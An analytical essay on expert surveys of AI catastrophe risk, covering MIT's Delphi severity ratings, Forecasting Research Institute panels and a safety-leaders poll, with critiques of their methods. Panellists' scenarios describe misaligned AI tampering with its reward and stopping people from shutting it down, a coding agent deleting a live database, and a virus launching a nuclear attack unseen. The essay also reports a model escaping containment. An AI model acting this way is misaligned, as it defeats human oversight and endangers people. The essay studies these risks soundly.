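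The list of risks came from an earlier project in which Slattery and others sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 categories. Many of these, such as loss of privacy and toxic content, rarely feature in discussions of catastrophe. War between states again has no category of its own. A human takeover fits best under "power centralization", but its definition focuses on unequal wealth and influence. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* cites a panellist who supported a rating with the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 stock index, which is only distantly related to a faction seizing a country.

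Panellists rated severity only for the risks they considered themselves expert in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 125 for misalignment, 120 for dangerous capabilities and 68 for competitive dynamics. This helps because a specialist in privacy law may know nothing about bioweapons. But it also means a different group rated each risk, and people often choose to work on a danger because it worries them. If cybersecurity experts are temperamentally gloomier than economists, cyberattacks will rank above unemployment even if the evidence for the two is equally strong.

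### The severity scale and the two scenarios

For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
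| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

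If a risk could cause several types of harm, panellists had to rate it by the highest level that any of them reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study. A risk could therefore reach level 5 through any one of ten types of harm.

The points give two separate measures. The points for level 5 are the chance of catastrophe. Mean severity is the average level, weighted by its probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20% on level 1, 30% on level 2, 30% on level 3, 15% on level 4 and 5% on level 5:

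(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

Mean severity treats each step up the scale as equally large, although level 2 involves no deaths and level 5 involves over a million. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, the same as a risk with a 50% chance of causing almost no harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The points for level 5 are a better measure of catastrophic risk.

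Panellists did all this twice, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current activities but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short because a more precise one, such as one that specified a share of national income, might have pulled answers towards a number whose practical meaning even experts wouldn't know. As a result, panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

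### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. These are very different events. Carlsmith equated a trillion dollars with about six Hurricane Katrinas, which makes $100 billion roughly 60% of one Katrina. Yet in the panellists' instructions, the top level for financial loss combined the words "economic collapse" with a range starting at $100 billion. Panellists could therefore have pictured anything from one bad hurricane season to a depression, depending on whether they went by the number or the words.

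It also matters whether the losses have to come from a single event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the question concerned harm from a risk over five years, which suggests a running total. The history of the threshold points the same way. The team had set it at $10 billion, then raised it after six people tested the survey, partly because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. (The change left a gap in the scale, so that a $50 billion loss is neither severe nor catastrophic.)

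On the cumulative reading, losses of $20 billion a year are enough to reach the $100 billion threshold. One panellist thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the harm from biased AI systems below that yearly figure, even with pragmatic measures. Unemployment could also reach the threshold. If two million people worldwide each lost a year's work at $50,000 because of AI, the losses would total $100 billion. That would be serious for those people, but few readers of a headline about AI catastrophes would think of job losses on this scale.

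Another panellist could not tell whether to count all the harm AI systems do or only the harm beyond what would have happened without them. If a biased medical formula replaces an expensive test that poor patients would never have received, the formula may kill some people through its errors but still save lives overall.

Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels aren't equivalent across areas of harm. They suggest authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also say panellists may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. A 20% chance of catastrophe could therefore refer to mass death, large financial losses or the end of democracy, and the published averages don't separate these.

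### The ranking

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity, in order of their chance of catastrophe:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
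| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception, weapons design or self-replication. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to attack others. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

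The team calculated the intervals by repeatedly redrawing the panel at random from the respondents, recalculating the mean each time and keeping the middle 95% of the results. The intervals show how much a mean might have changed with a different draw of similar experts. They are wide enough that the order of the top four risks could easily be due to chance. The interval for competitive dynamics, in fourth place, includes the top-ranked risk's mean of 21.5%.

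False information ranks fifth by mean severity, but not by chance of catastrophe. According to PPC Land, the experts gave environmental harm from data centres and AI hardware a 17% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. They evidently expected false information to do a lot of harm below the catastrophic level. Press coverage that presents the top five risks by severity as the five most likely catastrophes is mistaken.

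Experts gave lower estimates for every risk under pragmatic mitigations. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competitive dynamics and by less than a third for environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may consider some risks easier to reduce, that work on some may already be under way, and that higher initial estimates have more room to fall. The drop for competitive dynamics may be large simply because the scenario assumes that organisations and governments make an effort to address AI risks, which already rules out the most reckless kind of race.

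### Misalignment

The study defines misalignment as AI systems acting against ethical standards or against human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users. Such systems might use deception or manipulation to seek power or copy themselves. Misalignment was outside the top five for mean severity. Its estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 8 percentage points to 9% under pragmatic mitigations, which implies a starting figure of about 17%, roughly level with competitive dynamics and environmental harm and clearly above false information. PPC Land reported that 18% of panellists ranked misalignment among their top three concerns. That figure may be unreliable, because the same article wrongly names fraud and scams as the panel's most common concern, which was weapons and cyberattacks.

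The definition is broader than the usual one because it also counts a system as misaligned if it does exactly what its user wants but acts against ethical standards. The category's full title, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", sounds narrower, and some panellists objected that AI has no goals of its own. Another replied that it makes sense to speak of a goal whenever a system pursues a subtask nobody intended, such as a coding agent deleting part of a company's live database. The same panellist thought an AI system with access to a biology laboratory could create a virus that kills everyone while trying to solve a problem for people. The category covers both cases, which helps explain why the experts spread their points over so many levels.

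The panellists' comments also give reasons for the higher and lower estimates. One panellist expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete, without help, tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. Such systems could carry out long, sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure, and this panellist saw good reasons to think that misalignment would arise and go unnoticed at first. Under pragmatic mitigations, methods for detecting scheming might catch the problem in time, although much of the benefit would come from slower progress. Another panellist doubted that a single superintelligent system would appear within five years, and thought it more likely that many narrow systems with slightly wrong goals would each do limited economic or social damage. This panellist therefore put more weight on the middle of the scale.

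The panellists gave all these answers in 2025. By the time Axios covered the study in July 2026, an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. They might give a different number for misalignment now.

### Overlapping categories

The ranking of misalignment depends heavily on how panellists distinguished it from dangerous capabilities. Harm from dangerous capabilities, as defined in the study, may come from malicious people, misaligned AI systems or technical failures, so an AI takeover would fit both categories. It might also fit "competitive dynamics" if a company had rushed the system's release to beat a rival, and "governance failure" if regulators had allowed the release.

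Saeri and colleagues put harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon under weapons and cyberattacks, and harm that could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident under dangerous capabilities. They concede that the categories overlap in practice, and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The categories that matter most to catastrophe were therefore not mutually exclusive, although the explanation of the study's design says that the list was meant to be, and that this was important because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks.

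A made-up expert shows how much this can matter. The expert sees three possible catastrophes, only one of which can happen: a takeover by misaligned AI (9%), terrorists releasing a pathogen that AI helped them design (9%), and a technical failure in a very capable system (3%). The expert could count each catastrophe under every category that fits it, or only under the closest one:

| | Every category that fits | Closest category only |
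|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21% | 3% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 9% | 9% |
| Misalignment | 9% | 9% |

The expert's beliefs are the same in both columns, but dangerous capabilities ranks first in one and last in the other. If panellists mostly counted the first way, the category's definition nearly guarantees its lead over misalignment, so that lead isn't evidence that experts consider misuse a bigger danger than misalignment.

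Panellists do seem to have counted broadly. One rated dangerous capabilities as already causing severe harm because AI-enhanced drones had added to the casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war. Under the team's rule, soldiers using drones as weapons should count under weapons and cyberattacks instead.

The overlap also means readers can't add the estimates to get totals for broader categories. In the 2020 survey, the three misalignment scenarios were nearly separate shares of a whole, so adding them made sense. Here, adding misalignment to dangerous capabilities would give about 38%, but this counts any takeover twice. If every misalignment catastrophe also involved dangerous capabilities, the combined figure would be 21.5%. The combined estimate could lie anywhere between these two figures, and is more uncertain still because partly different people rated each risk.

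### Top-three concerns

In a separate question, all panellists saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). "Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer agree on basic facts because AI gives each of them misinformation that suits their existing beliefs.

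No single risk dominated the specialists' picks. If every panelist had used all three picks and the picks had been spread evenly across the 24 risks, 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each one. About twice that share chose the top-ranked risk, and nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out. Only a dozen or so more panelists chose it than chose the fifth-ranked risk.

The picks only partly match the severity ranking. Competitive dynamics had one of the highest severity scores but isn't among the top five picks. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are top picks but aren't in the top five for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the picks and twentieth by severity. Some of the mismatch must come from who answered, because specialists rated the severity of each risk and the whole panel made the picks. Panellists may also care about harms that the severity scale captures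 badly, such as people gradually losing the habit of thinking for themselves.

Overlapping categories have the opposite effect on this question. When giving probabilities, a panellist can count a takeover under both misalignment and dangerous capabilities, but here each panellist has only three picks and may not want to use two on the same concern. Between 22% and 40% of the panel chose at least one of the two categories, depending on how many chose both, so a single category combining them might have ranked first.

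### How far the rounds brought answers together

In later rounds, panellists saw charts of everyone's answers, the written reasons for them, and summaries that the team had prepared partly with language models. Some changed their minds. One rated governments as more responsible for unequal AI performance after reflecting that only governments can set binding rules. Others read the comments and kept their answers, including one who complained that colleagues were ignoring how often users deliberately provoke toxic content. The survey form automatically filled in each person's earlier answers, which made them easy to keep.

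For questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the team defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with a majority on the median itself. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items where the median rating of a group's vulnerability to a risk was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable".

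The team set no such standard for severity, and the panel remained divided on it after the third round. Most experts' overall severity scores were close to "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe. The published intervals allow a rough estimate of how sharply. The interval for dangerous capabilities is 9.5 points wide, and a 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors, so one standard error is about 2.4 points. If all 120 people with expertise in this risk answered, the standard deviation of their answers was about:

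2.4 × √120 ≈ 26 percentage points

That is larger than the mean of 21.5%, so many of these experts must have given much lower figures, and a minority must have given figures several times higher. The specialists were still far from agreement after three rounds of discussion. Answers to the main extinction question in the 2023 survey of AI authors were spread almost as widely.

Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than about risks like cybercrime, which have past cases to learn from. They recommend adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views design a study together, for disagreements that the Delphi method could not resolve.

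### Adding the figures and the 10% line

The study's most quoted finding is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. It is tempting to combine these probabilities. All 24 were above 5% even with mitigations, so under business as usual they add up to at least:

(18 × 10%) + (6 × 5%) = 210%

No probability can exceed 100%, so the figures can't describe separate slices of one total risk. Someone might instead treat the risks as independent, like rolls of 24 dice, and work out the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe:

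1 − (0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 89%

This is also wrong, because the risks share causes and a single disaster could count under several of them. If the catastrophes always occurred together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely single risk. The team didn't ask panellists for this combined probability and warns readers not to infer that panellists thought it was high.

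Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. The interval for false information, for example, already spans the line, running from 8.9% to 18.1%. The probabilities summarise the panellists' beliefs, not a record of past events. The panellists were not experienced forecasters, and forecasting panels that counted only far deadlier events gave much lower probabilities.

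The team nevertheless emphasizes the line when presenting the results. The count of 18 risks is the first takeaway in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary for general readers. The summary adds that most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The paper makes a similar argument, citing American guidelines for dam safety. But an engineer assessing a dam has a specific failure in mind, whereas these panellists could have been thinking of anything from a costly wave of fraud to the end of humanity.

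Five risks stayed above 10% under pragmatic mitigations, including inequality and unemployment at 11%. Misalignment, at 9%, was not among them. The two-point gap is small compared with the intervals around the leading estimates, which extend about five points or more in each direction. Another panel, or a slightly different severity scale, could easily reverse the order, so the list is weak evidence that ordinary precautions would deal with misalignment but not with unemployment.

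## Forecasting panels of AI experts and superforecasters

The Delphi panel's estimates will be hard to check because its categories were so loose. Forecasting panels try to avoid this problem by asking questions that can "resolve", meaning that once the date has passed, people who disagree about AI should still be able to agree on whether the event happened. The organisers collect written reasons as well as numbers, and they put the same questions to superforecasters for comparison with the experts.

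The Forecasting Research Institute has run two panels of this kind. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts thought a catastrophe far more likely than superforecasters did, and four months of argument hardly changed either group's forecasts. In a 2026 survey, experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher when assuming rapid AI progress than when assuming slow progress. Neither panel divided the risk among scenarios, so the evidence on which scenario is most likely comes mainly from the panelists' written reasons and from a question about much smaller disasters.

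### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI, while the others worked on pathogens, nuclear weapons, climate change or general long-run risks. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

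*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the tournament's forecasts of biological disasters, describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second discussion, after which everyone forecast again.

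An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused more than 10% of humanity to die within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for the superforecasters and the AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
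| Extinction through AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction through AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' figures are about six times as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. For extinction by 2030 they are 200 times as high, but few people can intuitively grasp the difference between one in a million and one in five thousand. In a separate test on the public, showing example odds greatly changed extinction estimates. Both groups thought most AI catastrophes would leave survivors, since the extinction figures for 2100 are 18% of the catastrophe figures for superforecasters and 25% for experts.

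Counting deaths makes a question easier to resolve but excludes any AI takeover that most people survive. Respondents to the 2020 survey of safety researchers could count a future in which humans survive but have no influence as an existential catastrophe, while the tournament's definitions would have excluded it.

The size of the disaster also changes which danger comes first. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100:

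| Cause | Over 10% of humanity dies | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters rated nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Which threat they consider biggest therefore depends on the harm threshold. The rows can also overlap, as the Delphi categories did. The four extinction figures add up to about 0.47%, while the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Medians don't have to add up, but part of the gap may be risk that forecasters couldn't attribute to any of the named causes.

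Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters wanted more work on AI risk. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they were asked at the end of the tournament to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on any of the risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI risk was underfunded at current spending levels.

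### Why neither group persuaded the other

Participants could win prizes for good explanations, yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side substantially changed the other's views. This is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will come soon enough to embarrass them, than if they weigh evidence as probability theory recommends. As support, Karger and colleagues note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other people saw.

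The first pattern could also arise without bias. In 2022, someone might have thought that AI would become dangerous only once it outperformed people, and that this was decades away. They would then have made ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. The superforecasters didn't change their views either, and they could have been looking for confirmation just as much.

Some participants later gave more mundane reasons. They had already spent months on the tournament by the time the two groups met, nobody required them to keep posting, and comment threads are a poor place for complicated arguments. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. (The institute followed up with a smaller collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters.)

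The organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for forecasts about dates after 2030, because a prize for a correct forecast about 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone. Participants predicted what the others would forecast, and those who came closest scored best. The best scorers gave lower estimates of AI risk. According to Hadshar, the AI experts in the top fifth by score had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

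That is a weak reason to trust the lower number. Only five AI experts were in the top fifth. The two groups predicted experts' views about equally well, and the superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting the views of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

### Routes to catastrophe in the written reasons

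In summaries of their members' arguments, the teams mentioned engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, self-replicating nanomachines, attacks on supply chains, and weapons nobody has thought of yet. The summaries show what forecasters had in mind when they estimated the risk from AI, but not how many found each route to catastrophe likely, so they can't be used to rank the routes.

The panelists often described catastrophes caused by misalignment. One team's AI expert argued that an advanced system would find it easier to tamper with its own reward than to earn it in the intended way. The system would expect people to shut it down if they noticed, so it would have to stop them first. In other accounts, people remain in charge. One forecaster thought overconfident armed forces would build AI into their planning without understanding it, which would make nuclear war more likely. Another account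 combines misalignment and war, so it would be hard to classify in a survey that lists them separately. In it, a military programme with lax safety rules trains a self-improving computer virus to seize control systems and start a nuclear war. The virus passes its test, then launches a real attack on its own without the staff's knowledge.

Sceptics focused on how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. About 10,000 people are thought to live in uncontacted tribes, and the tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. They argued that an AI system whose only goal was to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt these tribes down. Others replied that a system might kill people without aiming to, for example by lowering the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or by cooling the planet to suit its computers.

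The argument about remote tribes is a good one against extinction but doesn't apply to takeover, because an AI system could govern every country on Earth and leave the tribes alone. Some of the other disagreements bear on both extinction and takeover, and resemble those among Carlsmith's reviewers. Forecasters disagreed about whether safety research would keep up with AI development, and about whether people would give AI systems control of critical infrastructure for efficiency or refuse because of the risk. Many also doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to matter.

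### The participants' accuracy so far

The doubts about timing now look less justified. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172 in the tournament. On four measures of AI progress, the AI experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given that an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

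Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so these results give little reason to think the experts are more likely to be right about catastrophe. Experts had also expected more progress in green technology, and there they were wrong. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

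The institute also checked whether forecasters' short-range accuracy was related to how much long-term risk they saw, and found no significant link. This removes the most obvious argument for preferring the superforecasters' estimates, which is that people with better short-range records should also be better at judging the long range, but it doesn't support the experts' estimates either. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

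### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's second panel, LEAP, began in 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain that public debates about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. LEAP collects such forecasts every month from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. These experts are a broader group than the tournament's AI experts, many of whom had joined because they already worked on existential risk. LEAP also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

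*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeating questions to the same panel may also help separate real changes of mind from noise. The surveys have repeated few questions so far. The eighth survey, or "wave", was the first to repeat one, on AI's effect on society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The estimates of catastrophe come from Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and don't yet show a trend.

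In Wave 9, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The question's precise wording lets everyone agree that it didn't count, but also excludes an event close to what many people would have thought the question was about.

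### How the assumed pace of progress changes the risk

The tournament had already provided tentative evidence that risk estimates depend on how fast AI improves. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 2%. In a follow-up survey, participants assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, and the medians for extinction by 2100 were 1% and 6%. However, the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without giving a cause. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% without the assumption, so if the question is read literally, the assumption did not change their median.

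Wave 9 allowed a cleaner comparison because panellists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in two different worlds. A catastrophe again meant that over 10% of humanity (more than 800 million people) dies within five years. In the slow-progress world, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the detailed description of such a world in the panel's first survey, AI can write a good review of the scientific literature but rarely solves a hard problem by itself, it can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can slowly load a dishwasher. In the rapid-progress world, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. It writes prize-worthy novels, develops new cancer cures independently and does years of research in days or weeks.

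The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The middle row, with no assumption about pace, comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which gives no figure for 2100.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | – |
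| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the two later dates and by about twelve for 2030. Experts who gave optimistic reasons and those who gave pessimistic ones agreed that this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises had disagreed on much the same point.

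The experts' 2% forecast for 2050, which makes no assumption about pace, lies between the forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters (0.73%) and its AI experts (5%). The two panels recruited different kinds of expert, so the difference between their forecasts doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried since 2022. All of these figures are far below most of the Delphi panel's, which covered much smaller disasters.

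In the rapid world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for AI. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Dividing the slow world's 2% for AI by 30% suggests a total of nearly 7%. This isn't a strictly valid use of medians, but if the figure is roughly right, other causes contribute about five percentage points in either world, and nearly all of the rapid world's extra risk comes from AI.

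Some experts doubted that the division makes sense, arguing that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. The institute's summary leaves room for both views, because it calls the event "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others. A nuclear war that began after AI systems gave false warnings would be AI-related, but a forecaster might not think AI had directly caused it.

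Some harms depend less on the pace of AI progress. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion, about 50% more, with rapid progress. Benefits also depend on pace. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* summarises the next wave, in which the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress.

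### The dispute over how likely rapid progress is

To turn the figures for separate worlds into one estimate, a reader has to decide how likely each world is. If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, and *r* were the chance of rapid progress, the risk would be:

P(catastrophe) = (1 − *r*) × P(catastrophe, given slow) + *r* × P(catastrophe, given rapid)

For 2050 this gives 2% = (1 − *r*) × 1% + *r* × 5%, so *r* is 25%. The figures for 2030 give 24%. The experts answered as if rapid progress had about a one-in-four chance. The implied chance could be somewhat lower, because this calculation leaves out a moderate scenario that the panel's first survey also described.

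The institute had tried to measure this belief in its first wave and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The experts had answered a different question, so the apparent match is misleading. The forum writer titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events.

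A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert believes that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and that 10% would choose it anyway if it had not. If the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share of votes is:

(0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 10%) ≈ 28%

Under the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would believe rapid progress had only a 16% chance. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too, because the description of the scenarios was more than three pages long. If so, the 23% is an average of answers from people who understood the question differently.

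The institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as a predicted share of panellists. It defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct probability could never be scored, while votes can be counted. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted much of this but wanted the survey to ask for the direct probability as well. Asking both questions seems better, because the answers would show whether an expert doubted rapid progress or the panel's judgement.

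The reader who first noticed the problem also complained that even the slow scenario assumes implausibly fast progress. Other people had told the institute's researchers the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Progress since then has supported the second view, at least on programming. These points affect which row of the table a reader should look at, but not the Wave 9 estimates for each world.

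Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also had AI models forecast catastrophic risks each week. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The models do their own web searches and may well find the panel's published answers, so agreement between the models and the panel would not be independent confirmation.

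### Authoritarian rule and smaller disasters

Wave 9 came closest to covering human takeover, with a question about authoritarian government. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian. Those who gave higher numbers thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. These forecasts don't measure the chance that someone seizes power permanently, because a country's score can later improve.

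The panel ranked causes only for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Unusually, the superforecasters were more worried than the experts. Both groups thought such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies a chance by then of roughly 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

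Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary does not list misaligned goals among the causes.

Most of the causes describe where the harm happens, not why the AI system behaved as it did, so this result does not mean that the forecasters considered misalignment unlikely. For example, if a system running a power grid learned to hit a target in a way its designers never intended, and cut off several hospitals to do so, the deaths would count as an infrastructure error. If an AI agent broke into a bank's computers in pursuit of its own goal, that would count as a cyberattack.

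The most likely causes of 50 deaths may also differ from the most likely causes of 800 million. A transport accident can easily kill 50 people but can't kill a tenth of humanity. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon is in the lowest group for the 50-death event, yet it includes the release of an engineered pathogen, one of the few things on the list that could plausibly kill 800 million.

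## The 2026 poll of AI safety leaders on which scenarios need more work

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how to divide money between AI and other dangers, but not between different AI catastrophes. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked their guests which AI catastrophe scenarios needed more work. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of the 59 guests who agreed to share them. They wanted more work on human takeover and leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. This doesn't show that they thought human takeover was more likely, because the organisers asked where more effort should go, whereas Clarke and colleagues had asked in 2020 what would have gone wrong if AI had caused a catastrophe.

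According to a commenter on the post, the Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit as a small event for leaders in the existential risk field. The post describes its respondents as a self-selected group who had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. It adds that leaving out guests who wanted their answers kept private may bias the sample further.

### The overall estimate and the meaning of "disempowerment"

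Respondents first estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. The question doesn't mention AI, so these figures also cover catastrophes that don't involve AI. One respondent expected most of the danger to come from the side effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses.

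Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One didn't count a future in which people's considered preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another counted only futures that preserve few or none of humanity's values, so a deliberate handover to a successor species that shares those values wouldn't count. A third thought permanent disempowerment was quite likely but might not be bad. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their lives even now.

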